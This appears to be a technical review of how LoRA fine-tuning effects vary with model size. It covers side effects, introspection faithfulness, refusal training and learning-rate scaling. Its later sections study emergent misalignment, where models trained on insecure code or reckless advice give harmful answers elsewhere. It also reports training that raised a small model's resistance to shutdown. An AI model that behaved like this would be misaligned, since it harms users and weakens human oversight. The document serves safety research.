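Many of the original effects were small. After training on one of the datasets for threats, the 1.7B model gave threatening answers to 3 of 96 test prompts. Training on one of the drunk-driving datasets affected its answers to 27 of 80. Each effect counts once in the total, regardless of its size.

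The transfer rate also varied by behaviour. For nineteenth-century answers, 85% of datasets transferred to all five models, compared with 55% for drunk driving. The scoring may explain part of this gap, rather than any difference in how well the behaviours transfer. The untrained 1.7B model scored zero for nineteenth-century answers, so any sign of the behaviour after training would have exceeded its baseline. Ye and colleagues required at least three answers showing the behaviour when they selected the datasets, but they set no such minimum for transfer. If the other models also started at zero, one answer in period style from each would have been enough to count as transfer.

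A second problem is that ordinary training data can meet the threshold for some behaviours. For a later release of the collection, Ye and colleagues trained 40 models on random samples of standard instruction data and required each new dataset to beat those models' average by three standard deviations, a safeguard similar to Schreiber and Goldstein's secure-code control. The 72% figure predates this rule, so it may include some general effects of fine-tuning. Even under the stricter rule, 71% of datasets raised the 1.7B model's resistance to shutdown, whatever behaviour the researchers had selected them for. Ye and colleagues believe that this training makes the model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which it otherwise often answers with disclaimers or stock refusals.

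### Repeating the training at the same size

If a side effect appears in the 1.7B model but not in the 14B model, the difference may not be due to size, because the effect might not reappear even in another 1.7B model. Ye and colleagues checked this by training Qwen3-1.7B again on 540 datasets from the later release. Of these datasets, 66% passed the strict rule a second time, and 75% were above the base rate.

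So a quarter of these effects fell below even the lower threshold when the model stayed the same. This makes the failure of 18% of datasets at 14B seem like weaker evidence that model size prevents transfer. The comparison is rough because the later release has 18 behaviours, revised tests and a different judge. Still, without repeated runs at both sizes, we can't tell whether a dataset fails on large models or just works some of the time.

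Ye and colleagues report that the datasets that failed on retraining mostly had low scores at first, but the median first scores were close, at 0.089 for those that failed and 0.103 for those that passed. A slightly stronger effect in the first run would therefore not have made failure much less likely.

Transfer was also less common when the effect was hard to predict from the data. Three language models read each dataset and guessed which of the eight behaviours it would produce. When they guessed correctly, the effect transferred to all five models for 84% of datasets, compared with 53% when all three were wrong. The best reason to screen training data with a small model is to find side effects that a reader would miss, but these are also the effects least likely to carry over to other models.

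### When the task transfers but the self-report does not

In Shenoy and colleagues' experiment, the adapter learned to describe behaviours from examples of correct descriptions. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models only to make choices, then tested whether the models could describe how they made those choices.

Their adapters learn to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters. Each character has hidden preferences about one kind of object, set by five random weights between −100 and 100. A character called Prometheus, for example, chooses between hotels by distance from the centre, room size, guest rating, noise and age. The value of hotel $x$ to Prometheus is

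$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i \, \frac{x_i - a_i^{\min}}{a_i^{\max} - a_i^{\min}}$$

where $x_i$ is the hotel's figure for attribute $i$, the fraction rescales that figure to run from 0 to 1 over its allowed range, and $p_i$ is the hidden weight. In training, the model sees two hotels and learns to answer A or B. The weights never appear in the data.

The test produces two more sets of weights for each character. Atkinson and colleagues infer one set from the model's choices. They get the other by asking the model, in a separate conversation, how heavily it weighs each attribute, and averaging its answers. The correlation between the inferred and true weights measures how well the model learned the task. The correlation between the inferred and stated weights measures faithfulness, or how well the model describes its own choices.

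Rank-8 adapters trained on Qwen3 at 0.6B, 4B, 8B, 14B and 32B all learned the task about equally well, with correlations near 0.9. If only the choices were measured, the training recipe would appear to transfer almost perfectly from 0.6B to 32B.

The results for faithfulness were completely different. Before training, every model above 0.6B described its choices better than chance, and larger models did better, probably because common sense about hotels guided both the choices and the descriptions. Training replaced those common-sense preferences with random ones, and the descriptions stopped matching the choices. Only the 32B model began to recover. The 4B and 8B models ended with negative correlations, so their stated weights tended to contradict their choices. Atkinson and colleagues have only a speculative explanation for this.

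The 32B result became much stronger with some tuning. After 1,000 training steps, the tuned model had a task score of 0.82 and a faithfulness of 0.25. By step 3,000, the task score had risen to 0.92 and faithfulness to 0.83. Anyone who stopped training at step 1,000, when the model had mostly learned the task, would have missed the rise in faithfulness.

Faithful self-description may not need a model of about 32B. Although the standard recipe failed at 14B, the researchers made that model's descriptions much more accurate by training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers. Training only later layers did not have this effect. The researchers also tried 15 combinations of settings for the 32B model and chose the one with the best average of task score and faithfulness, whereas the five-size comparison used one standard set.

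A check on another model family does favour the larger model. Atkinson and colleagues tried 15 sampled configurations on the E4B and 31B versions of Gemma-4. The only runs with both a task score of at least 0.9 and a faithfulness of at least 0.8 were on the 31B model. Every other run that learned the task well had a faithfulness of 0.3 or less. The late jump seen in Qwen did not recur in Gemma, where faithfulness either rose with the task score or stayed low, so the Qwen training curve would have been a poor guide to when to stop training Gemma.

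The testing method also mattered. When the researchers let the Qwen3-32B adapters reason before answering, faithfulness stayed fairly high throughout training, without the early collapse. This result comes from one training run, and the main experiments also used a single fixed seed. Results can vary considerably between seeds, so the exact model size at which faithfulness returns is uncertain.

### Refusal training for reasoning models

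Safety training aims to make a model refuse harmful requests, a behaviour that is easy to recognise at any model size. It can also damage the abilities that make a model useful. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tested whether a LoRA adapter could teach refusal without that damage. They used three models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs: a 7B and a 14B Qwen model and an 8B Llama model.

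The training data paired harmful requests with a short refusal. The researchers compared full fine-tuning with a rank-1 adapter on the feed-forward parts of each layer. They measured safety by having a separate safety model judge the answers to two sets of harmful questions. They measured reasoning with tests of mathematics, science and programming, averaging over eight attempts at each question.

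Full fine-tuning made all three models much safer but worse at reasoning. The adapter made them about as safe and kept most of their reasoning ability. The 14B model became slightly worse at programming and the 8B model slightly worse at mathematics, while the 7B model sometimes improved. The paper plots these results but gives no table of scores by size, so it is stronger evidence that the method works at each size than that the effect is equal across sizes.

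To make the programming tests a fair comparison, Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed the line announcing a Python script that normally begins the model's answer. That line made fully fine-tuned models write code when they would otherwise have refused, and it stopped the reasoning models from thinking first. Keeping it would have made full fine-tuning seem less harmful to programming performance than it was.

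They chose the recipe's details on the 14B model, where rank 1 did as well as or better than higher ranks, and training 16 middle layers out of 48 was nearly as good as training all of them. The main results show that rank 1 is also enough at 7B and 8B, but whether the middle layers are also the best choice at those sizes is untested.

The recipe did fail on one model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, where the adapter gave no good compromise between safety and ability. Xue and Mirzasoleiman attribute this to the kind of ability at stake, since this model follows instructions but has no special reasoning training. Their argument rests on a simplified model in which both the old ability and the new task are matrices. The loss on the old ability after LoRA training is at most about

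$$C \cdot \frac{r - r_{\text{new}}}{\text{intdim}}$$

Here $C$ is the loss of a model that has completely forgotten the ability, $r$ is the adapter's rank, and $r_{\text{new}}$ is the rank that the new task needs. The intrinsic dimension, intdim, measures how many directions the old ability is spread across. If the adapter has three more ranks than it needs, the limit is 2.5% of $C$ when the intrinsic dimension is 118.5 and 19% when it is 15.5. They suggest that reasoning is spread across enough directions to tolerate the extra ranks, but instruction following is not.

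This plausibly explains why LoRA protects reasoning, but it doesn't explain the failure very well. The paper's default rank is 1, and refusal needs a rank of at least 1. If the 1.5B experiment used the default, there was no excess rank to cause damage. The failed model is also far smaller than the other three and comes from an older generation, so size remains a possible cause. Running the same recipe on a reasoning model of about 1.5B would help separate the two explanations.

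### A gain that shrinks with size

An experiment outside safety suggests that larger models don't simply get more out of the same training, although the introspection results might point the other way. In *Does Learning Protein Folding Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained rank-16 adapters on questions about the shapes of proteins, such as whether two parts of a molecule touch. The training set covered 1,000 proteins, with 12 questions each. They then tested the models on ten benchmarks of spatial, graph, scientific and general reasoning.

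The table gives the lift in average accuracy over each model's own score without the adapter. Each figure is the mean of three seeds.

| Model | Lift in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 5.41 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4.84 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.22 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1.53 |
| Gemma-4-12B-IT | 0.07 |

Within the Qwen3.5 family, the gain fell by about 40% from the smallest model to the largest. The largest single gains were on SpatialViz, a spatial test, in the 2B and 4B models. Larger models may already have more of whatever the protein questions teach, or smaller models may benefit more from practice at giving answers in the required form. Liu and colleagues tested the second explanation by training an adapter to copy answer codes in the same layout, which lowered the average by 0.09 points. But they ran this control only on the 9B model, where the gain was smallest, so the formatting effect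 could still be larger at 2B. They leave open whether the training teaches reasoning or helps the models use what they already know.

The gains differed more between model families than between sizes. The 8B InternVL model gained less than half as much as the 9B Qwen model, and the 12B Gemma model gained essentially nothing, with two seeds slightly up and one down. Qwen's results were consistent across three sizes, but extrapolating from them would have given a bad prediction for Gemma.

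### The sizes and families behind these results

In each of these five projects, the longest series of sizes within one family uses some version of Qwen.

| Experiment | Longest series in one family | Largest model relative to smallest | Other models in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenoy and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | 23 times | none |
| Ye and colleagues | Qwen3, 1.7B to 14B | 8 times | Llama-3.2, 1B and 3B |
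| Atkinson and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6B to 32B | 53 times | Gemma-4, E4B and 31B |
| Xue and Mirzasoleiman | Qwen reasoning models, 7B and 14B | 2 times | Llama reasoning model, 8B |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3.5, 2B to 9B | 4.5 times | InternVL3.5-8B, Gemma-4-12B-IT |

None of these comparisons goes above 32B, although Schreiber and Goldstein's insecure-code experiments include a 70B model among their 12. Shenoy and colleagues did much of their work at 70B, but they didn't train smaller Llama models in the same way. The team that wants to go from Llama 8B to Llama 70B would be making a ninefold jump to a model more than twice as large as any in the table, and these comparisons cover the Llama family only up to 8B.

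## Why does model size change what an adapter learns?

Repeating the same training on a larger model can strengthen an effect, weaken it or leave it unchanged. At least three things could explain a difference. At the same rank, a larger model's adapter has more parameters, so it can learn more. The larger model may also have more abilities that the adapter can elicit. Or the training settings may suit one model better than the other, in which case the apparent effect of size comes from the settings.

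### How much an adapter can hold

For a matrix with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, a rank-$r$ adapter has $r(d+k)$ parameters. Across $L$ layers of width $n$, the adapter's total size grows roughly in proportion to $rLn$, while the frozen weights grow with $Ln^2$. Going from the 8B to the 70B Llama model doubles the width and multiplies the number of layers by 2.5. A rank-16 adapter therefore becomes about five times as large, but it makes up a smaller share of the model because the base model becomes nearly nine times as large.

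Whether the extra capacity matters depends on how much training data there is. Thinking Machines Lab compared full fine-tuning with adapters of ranks 1 to 512. On small and medium-sized datasets, adapters with enough capacity matched full fine-tuning in loss (the average error in predicting each token of the training answers) after the same number of steps. Lower-rank adapters kept pace at first, then fell behind, and did so sooner the lower their rank. Their loss kept falling, but more slowly.

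An adapter's performance depends on which matrices it is applied to as well as its parameter count. On Llama-3.1-8B, an adapter on the attention matrices alone did worse than one on the feed-forward matrices alone, although both had about 250 million parameters.

A rough calculation makes lack of capacity an unlikely reason for a side effect to appear in one model and not another. Thinking Machines Lab cites earlier work in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter, and estimates that memorising typical training text takes about 1 bit per token. At 2 bits per parameter, the 17.4 million parameters of a rank-16 adapter on Qwen3-1.7B could hold about 35 million bits. Each of Ye and colleagues' side-effect datasets has about 150 answers. Even at 200 tokens per answer, memorising a whole dataset would take about 30,000 bits, less than a thousandth of the adapter's capacity.

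Larger datasets can fill a small adapter. Baseten (2025), a company that trains and serves models, tested adapters on writing up clinical notes. Ranks 1 and 4 began to lag behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, or 30 million output tokens at about 1,000 per example, while rank 8 and above kept up. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation gives a capacity of 24 million bits at rank 4 and 48 million at rank 8. This crude estimate matches the results surprisingly well, which may be partly luck.

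*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) compared adapters with full fine-tuning on nine Qwen3 and Llama models, using 5,000 examples from each of four commercial tasks. Full fine-tuning did at least as well in all 72 matched comparisons, but rank-64 adapters typically achieved 98% of its improvement. With default settings, the average gap in loss shrank from 0.008 nats at 0.6B parameters to 0.003 at 32B (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Capacity could explain why the gap narrowed with size, but the gap was very small even at 0.6B.

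Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that LoRA and full fine-tuning leave weight matrices with very different structures, even when they reach a similar loss. The resulting models may therefore behave differently outside the training task.

The capacity explanation is easy to test by raising the rank of the small model's adapter. A rank-80 adapter on the 8B Llama model has about as many parameters as a rank-16 adapter on the 70B model. If the behaviour still appears only at 70B, the number of adapter parameters isn't the reason.

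### The 2024 scaling law

Google researchers had already compared the value of a larger model with that of a larger adapter. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, trained models of 1B to 16B on translation and summarisation and fitted this formula to the results:

$$\hat{\mathcal L}(X, D_f) = A \cdot \frac{1}{X^{\alpha}} \cdot \frac{1}{D_f^{\beta}} + E$$

$\hat{\mathcal L}$ is the predicted loss on new examples of the task, which they measured as perplexity (lower is better). $D_f$ is the number of fine-tuning examples. $X$ is whichever other quantity they varied, such as the size of the model or the adapter. $E$ is the loss that remains however large $X$ and $D_f$ become, and $A$ sets the scale of the rest. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how quickly the loss falls as $X$ and $D_f$ grow. (This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the scaling constant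 in LoRA.)

The fitted exponents for LoRA imply the following changes in the reducible loss, the part above $E$:

| Task | Double the model | Double the adapter | Double the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German translation | −22% | +0.1% | −5.5% |
| English–Chinese translation | −19% | −0.3% | −1.7% |
| Summarisation | −7% | less than 0.1% change | −2.1% |

By this measure, a larger base model helped far more than a larger adapter, though the comparison isn't entirely even because Zhang and colleagues varied adapter size only on the 1B model. The law also poorly predicted the 16B results for English–Chinese translation with LoRA, which they attribute to the small number of model sizes and an unstable pretraining run. Later evidence also suggests that rank has a modest effect. On Qwen3 models of 4B and 8B, O'Neill and colleagues found that raising the rank from 8 to 64 lowered the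 loss by at most 0.010 nats, and raising it to 128 brought almost no further improvement.

The law predicts loss on the training task. It can't predict whether a behaviour will spread to other situations, and loss can be a poor measure even of performance on the task itself. When O'Neill and colleagues trained models for up to eight passes through the same data, the loss on new examples began to rise after about two passes, but the scores another language model gave the answers held steady or improved. On some tasks, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size but got worse scores.

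### Drawing out an ability or teaching one

If a larger adapter adds so little, the advantage of a larger model probably comes from its frozen weights. Fine-tuning can elicit an ability that the base model has but rarely uses, or teach one that it lacks. Scores before training may not distinguish the two cases, since a model can score zero in both.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure that could separate them:

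$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\ell_i - L_{\text{test}}\right)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on training example $i$ just before it trains on that example, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples. When losses are measured in bits, the sum estimates how much generally useful information the model learned from the data.

Suppose two models each have a loss of 5 bits on a correct answer before training and 1 bit afterwards. If the first model's loss drops to 1 after two examples, its excess over the final loss adds up to (5 − 1) + (5 − 1) = 8 bits. If the second model's loss falls steadily over 1,000 examples, its excess averages 2 bits and adds up to about 2,000. The first model needed far less information to reach the same loss, as we would expect if it already had the ability.

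*Bits That Count* applies this measure to language models and reports that a few bits, often from a single example, can bring out much of a model's best performance when the model already has the ability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half the performance gap. The rank-1 introspection adapter, which worked on a single layer, is consistent with these results.

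A quick fall in loss isn't enough to show elicitation, though. Donoway and colleagues point out that a model can learn the answer format early, before it gains any ability to answer correctly. Experimenters therefore need to measure the ability itself as well as the loss.

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* provides the most direct evidence on size. It trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on 29 worked solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The 32B model recovered substantial reasoning performance, and a rank-1 adapter also worked well at that size. The 1.5B and 7B models gained little or got worse, even though their validation loss improved. Twenty-nine solutions can hardly teach a model to reason from scratch, so the 32B model must have had most of the necessary ability before training.

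Differences within a single model support the same explanation. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) measured how quickly a model learned the identifiers of medical terms. It learned fastest when it already had some knowledge of the link between a term and its identifier, even if it didn't reliably give the right identifier when asked. One model could have partial knowledge of a term while another has none. If larger models have partial knowledge of more facts, the same training will seem to work better on them.

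By contrast, model size made little difference to learning the fictitious characters' preferences in Atkinson and colleagues' experiment. Those preferences were random, so no model could have known them beforehand.

Elicitation can also make lift shrink with size, as perhaps with the protein-folding adapters, because a larger model may have less ability left to draw out. But since elicitation can explain both growth and shrinkage, we need independent evidence that the model had the ability before training.

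A team that wants its model to ask about missing details could test the untrained models to help determine whether the adapter elicited the behaviour or taught it. Suppose the 70B model learns the behaviour from 20 examples and the 8B model needs 5,000. If the untrained 70B model already asks in a few of 100 attempts at each request, or asks reliably with a better prompt, the adapter probably elicited the behaviour. If instead neither untrained model ever asks and both improve slowly as the training data grow, the adapter probably taught it.

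The 70B model might also learn everything faster. The team could check this by training both models on an arbitrary rule, such as asking a question only when a request has an odd number of words. If the 70B model learned that rule much faster too, its advantage wouldn't be specific to abilities it already had.

### When the learning rate creates a size effect

A learning rate that is too low leaves an adapter undertrained, and one that is too high makes training unstable. If the best rate differs between two models, using the same rate for both can make size seem to matter when it doesn't.

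In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, all 16 runs of Llama-3.1-8B at a learning rate of 0.003 failed to improve on the untrained loss, but the model trained normally at 0.001. Larger models were generally the first to become unstable, so an experimenter who tried only 0.003 could have concluded that larger models learn these tasks less well.

In *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) worked out how the best learning rate should change with model width $n$ and adapter rank $r$. The relationship depends on which adapter matrix, $A$ or $B$, starts with random numbers (the other starts at zero) and on the constant that multiplies $BA$.

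| Random matrix | Multiplier | Best rate is proportional to | If the rank is 16 times higher | If the width doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | fixed | $n^{-1/2}r^{-1/2}$ | divide by 4 | divide by 1.4 |
| $A$ | $1/r$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | no change | divide by 1.4 |
| $B$ | fixed | $n^{-1}$ | no change | divide by 2 |

The derivation simplifies training to a single trainable layer, one training example and an optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient. The experiments on language, image and mixed models still mostly matched the predictions about rank. They varied the rank within each model, so they give much weaker support for the predictions about width.

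The evidence on width is mixed. Thinking Machines Lab found an effect that differed between Llama and Qwen models. O'Neill and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula and found no clear dependence on width for LoRA. A learning rate of 0.001 was close to the best for all model sizes from 0.6B to 32B.

These findings may be compatible. Qwen3-32B is 2.5 times as wide as Qwen3-1.7B, so the square-root rule predicts that the best learning rate falls by a factor of about 1.6. O'Neill and colleagues tried rates roughly three times apart, so they could easily have missed such a shift. They also lowered the rate gradually during each run, whereas Thinking Machines Lab held it constant. Moderate changes in width may need little adjustment to the rate, as long as the shared rate is well below the one at which the larger model becomes unstable.

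Changes in rank can matter more, which casts some doubt on the 2024 scaling law. Zhang and colleagues chose a learning rate on the 1B model, used it for every rank from 4 to 128, and added $BA$ without dividing by the rank. If they started with a random $A$, as is usual, the first row of the table suggests that the best rate at rank 128 was about 5.7 times lower than at rank 4. The larger adapters may have seemed useless partly because the rate was too high. This is only a possibility, because they used a different optimiser from the one in the theory, but they do acknowledge that their LoRA settings were imperfect in some cases.

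A poor learning rate can distort other comparisons too. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* warns that people often keep their old rate when they switch from full fine-tuning to LoRA, which typically needs a rate about ten times higher. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) tuned the rate separately for ordinary LoRA and a variant called PiSSA on Gemma-3-1B. Both reached about 20% accuracy in mathematics at batch sizes of up to 128 examples per update, but got worse from 256 upwards, even with the best rate.

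### Two planning adapters with similar gains

An adapter may change different things in two models even when it improves both by the same amount. Tian, Hu and colleagues reported such a case in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (October 2026). They trained adapters on Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B to plan multi-day trips. The model looks up flights, hotels and distances over many steps, then submits a plan, which a program scores. A run that produces no usable plan scores zero.

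Each Qwen model works inside a harness, which consists of the prompts, tools and control code around it. Another language model first improved the harness for each Qwen model over several rounds. The researchers then collected each model's best runs in its improved harness and trained its adapter on them. They tested the adapters in the original harness, on 72 tasks that were not used for training or harness design.

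| Held-out result in the original harness | 4B, no adapter | 4B, adapter | 9B, no adapter | 9B, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.164 | 0.290 | 0.323 | 0.454 |
| Runs that delivered a plan | 55% | 78% | 97% | 95–96% |
| Runs that failed through loops or step limits | 65% | 45% | 34% | 31% |
| Runs that failed mainly because the plan was poor | 8% | 14% | 28% | 5% |

The gains of 0.126 and 0.131 are almost the same, but at 4B the adapter mainly helped the model finish the task. At 9B, the model already finished nearly every time, and the adapter improved the plans.

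The average score is the delivery rate multiplied by the average score of the delivered plans. At 4B, extra deliveries account for about 0.07 of the 0.126 gain. The rest comes from a rise in the average score of delivered plans from about 0.30 to 0.37, although this may partly reflect which tasks now get a plan. At 9B, the whole gain comes from better plans, whose average score rose from about 0.33 to 0.48.

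Model size is only one possible reason for the difference, because the two adapters also had different training data. The 4B adapter learned from 82 runs by a model that had only recently begun to finish most of its tasks. The 9B adapter learned from 98 runs by a model that already finished most of its tasks, and Tian and colleagues set a higher minimum score for including those runs. Since each model learned from its own successes, both adapters may have brought out abilities the models already sometimes showed in a better harness.

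The adapters also covered different matrices. Tian and colleagues tried two versions at each size and chose the better one on the development tasks. The held-out gains for all four were:

| Matrices with an adapter | 4B | 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention only | +0.126 | +0.048 |
| Attention and feed-forward | +0.095 | +0.131 |

The gain seems to shrink with model size when adapters are attention-only, but to grow when they are on both kinds of matrix, although the latter difference is small enough to be noise. In a second, larger set of training runs with adapters on both kinds of matrix, the 4B model gained more than the 9B model (0.117 versus 0.072). Every LoRA run used a learning rate of 0.0001, which could also have contributed to the differences if it suited one model better.

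A control on the 9B model shows that the content of the training runs mattered. Tian and colleagues trained another adapter on the same prompts with the answers shuffled between them, and its held-out score was 0.227 below the base model's. They did not repeat this control at 4B.

The effect of size also depended on the harness. In the improved harness, the 4B adapter still raised the held-out score by 0.082, but the 9B adapter raised it by only 0.007, well within noise. Testing only in that harness would have suggested that the training worked on the smaller model and failed on the larger one. Training four more adapters, using each model on the other's runs with both choices of matrices, would help separate the effect of size from that of the data.

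## How far can small models support a claim about larger ones?

A team that can afford to train fifty adapters at 8B may not be able to afford one at 671B, even when it cares most about the larger model. Emergent misalignment is a good test of how far such a team can rely on results from small models. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Other teams have since looked for the effect in models from 1B to 671B, and they disagree about whether model size affects it.

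### Insecure code in twelve open models

Schreiber and Goldstein covered the widest range of sizes. Their comparison of insecure with secure code used rank-32 adapters on 12 open models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families. Each run made one pass through 5,400 examples in 43 training steps. The smallest size in the abstract is 8B, but the full results include a 4B Qwen3 model.

To measure misalignment, they gave each model 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and collected three completions of each. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored every completion from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. The table gives the average score after secure code minus the average after insecure code, so a positive gap means the model was less aligned after insecure code. An asterisk marks a gap that is significant at the 5% level.

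| Model | Total parameters | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, pretrained-only | 671B | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120B | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pretrained-only | 70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70B | 0.33 | −0.37* |
| Qwen3-30B, pretrained-only | 30B | 0.34 | 1.00* |
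| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30B | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20B | −1.46 | −0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8B | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pretrained-only | 8B | 0.07 | no result |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4B | −0.28 | 0.28 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both instruct models above 200B, had a significant positive gap with both seeds. Schreiber and Goldstein also fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service and found a gap of 2.38. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, so they used an outside estimate of 200B. Across the 13 models, the correlation between size and average gap was 0.67 (p = 0.012). Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that the effect doesn't reliably emerge below some capacity threshold.

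Other evidence supports the result for large models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares training on insecure code with training on secure code in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B and the 397B version of Qwen3.5, and reports that alignment fell in all four after the insecure-code training. Its main comparison includes no small models, so it can't show whether size is the reason.

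### How much can thirteen models show?

The trend depends heavily on the few largest models. The correlation between the published gaps and total size is about 0.79, somewhat higher than the reported figure. Among the nine models of 120B parameters or fewer, it is only about 0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few points. A real size threshold could produce this pattern, but so could something else the largest models share.

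Model family may explain some of the differences between small and large models. DeepSeek appears only at 671B, so the data can't separate the effect of its size from that of its family. Comparisons within a family are more informative. For the Qwen3 instruct models, the average gap rises from 0.00 at 4B to 0.27 at 30B and 1.12 at 235B, which is the best evidence here that size matters. The gap also rises for the pretrained-only Llama models, from 0.07 at 8B (one seed) to 1.53 at 70B. But for the Llama instruct models it falls from 0.20 at 8B to −0.02 at 70B, although these come from different releases. The two DeepSeek models are the same size but have average gaps of 3.74 and 1.82.

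How parameters are counted also matters. Many large models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parameters are active for each token. Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion per token, while a 70B Llama model uses all 70 billion. Schreiber and Goldstein count total parameters, reasoning that all of them may influence what fine-tuning does. If they had counted active parameters, both 70B Llama models would rank above Qwen3-235B, and the division at 200B would disappear.

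Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that either the two models with the largest gaps or differences between model families could be driving the correlation. Their advice that developers treat parameter count as a risk factor is less cautious.

### Misalignment that appears late in training

The number of training steps could also create an apparent threshold. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints throughout training and looked for the last one at which the insecure and secure versions of a model did not differ significantly. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, the model had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-coding task by that checkpoint, and at least 90% in five of the seven.

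They therefore recommend early stopping, which means ending training after the model learns the task but before the misalignment appears. OpenAI's service doesn't give access to intermediate checkpoints, so for GPT-4o they instead cut the learning rate to 3% of its default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

Early stopping may hide misalignment in some models. Schreiber and Goldstein tested two early-stopped models under system prompts meant to elicit bad behaviour, such as an instruction to be evil. Under the malicious, evil and insecure-code prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, compared with 21–27% for the secure-code version and 52–53% for the fully trained one. The early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 was much closer to its secure-code version. Under the evil prompt, it gave misaligned answers 45% of the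 time, compared with 36% for the secure-code version and 74% for the fully trained one.

The timing also differed between models. The last safe checkpoint came at step 8 in both DeepSeek-V3.1 runs, at steps 12 and 24 for Qwen3-235B, at step 28 for Llama-3.1-70B and at step 32 for the pretrained-only Qwen3-30B. The checkpoint analysis ended at step 40. If smaller models generally turn later, an 8B model might need 60 steps and would look immune at 40. This is only a possibility, because the pretrained-only DeepSeek model was safe until step 36 despite its size. Training the small models for longer would be an easy way to check.

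### A different dataset, and no threshold

Schreiber and Goldstein also trained the 12 open models on reckless medical advice. This time all 12 became significantly misaligned, including the 4B model. Larger models still tended to be more misaligned, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90. Early stopping didn't help, because the misalignment appeared when the models had made, on average, only 38.6% of their eventual progress on the training loss.

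Some of this may not be emergent misalignment in the strict sense. Many of the 240 sentences are about harm and human safety, which are directly relevant to reckless medical advice. A model that has learned to disregard patients' safety might do badly on those sentences without having changed more broadly.

Changing the measure has a similar effect, even with the insecure-code adapters. Schreiber and Goldstein also gave the models TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Scores fell significantly in 13 runs, including both seeds of the pretrained-only Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 7 runs on the alignment test. Since insecure code does affect an 8B model by this measure, the 200B threshold applies only to one dataset and one test.

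Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier results that show how much the training data matter when the model stays the same. Chua and colleagues found no misalignment in Qwen3-32B after training on insecure code, but about 42% after training on bad medical advice.

### Misalignment in models of 1B to 70B

Several projects in 2026 produced emergent misalignment in models far smaller than 200B, mostly by training on bad advice instead of code. Nutter and colleagues' adapters for Qwen3-14B, described earlier, are one example. The smallest clear case is Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three rank-32 adapters for it, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. On 168 prompts from other domains, the adapted models gave coherent but misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3%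 of the time, respectively.

Rates like these need to be compared with rates after harmless training. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two odd but harmless datasets, one about unpopular aesthetic preferences and one full of toilet humour. The models gave misaligned answers 5.9% and 4.5% of the time. They also rescored one set of answers with different judges and cut-off rules, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A rate of 5% in a small model would therefore mean little. Haseeb and Tahir's rates are too high to be likely results of harmless training or scoring choices alone, although the two studies used different models and judges.

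Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained adapters on Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. They built 12 training sets by crossing three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), then tested every adapter on every combination. Misalignment spread more to prompts that shared the training data's task than to prompts that shared its topic. A model trained on bad medical advice is thus more likely to give bad financial advice than to write a misleading medical summary. Some prompts, such as a request to summarise a passage of mathematics, leave little room for a harmful answer that still makes sense. A small model could easily seem immune if the test uses only prompts like these or tasks that differ from the training task.

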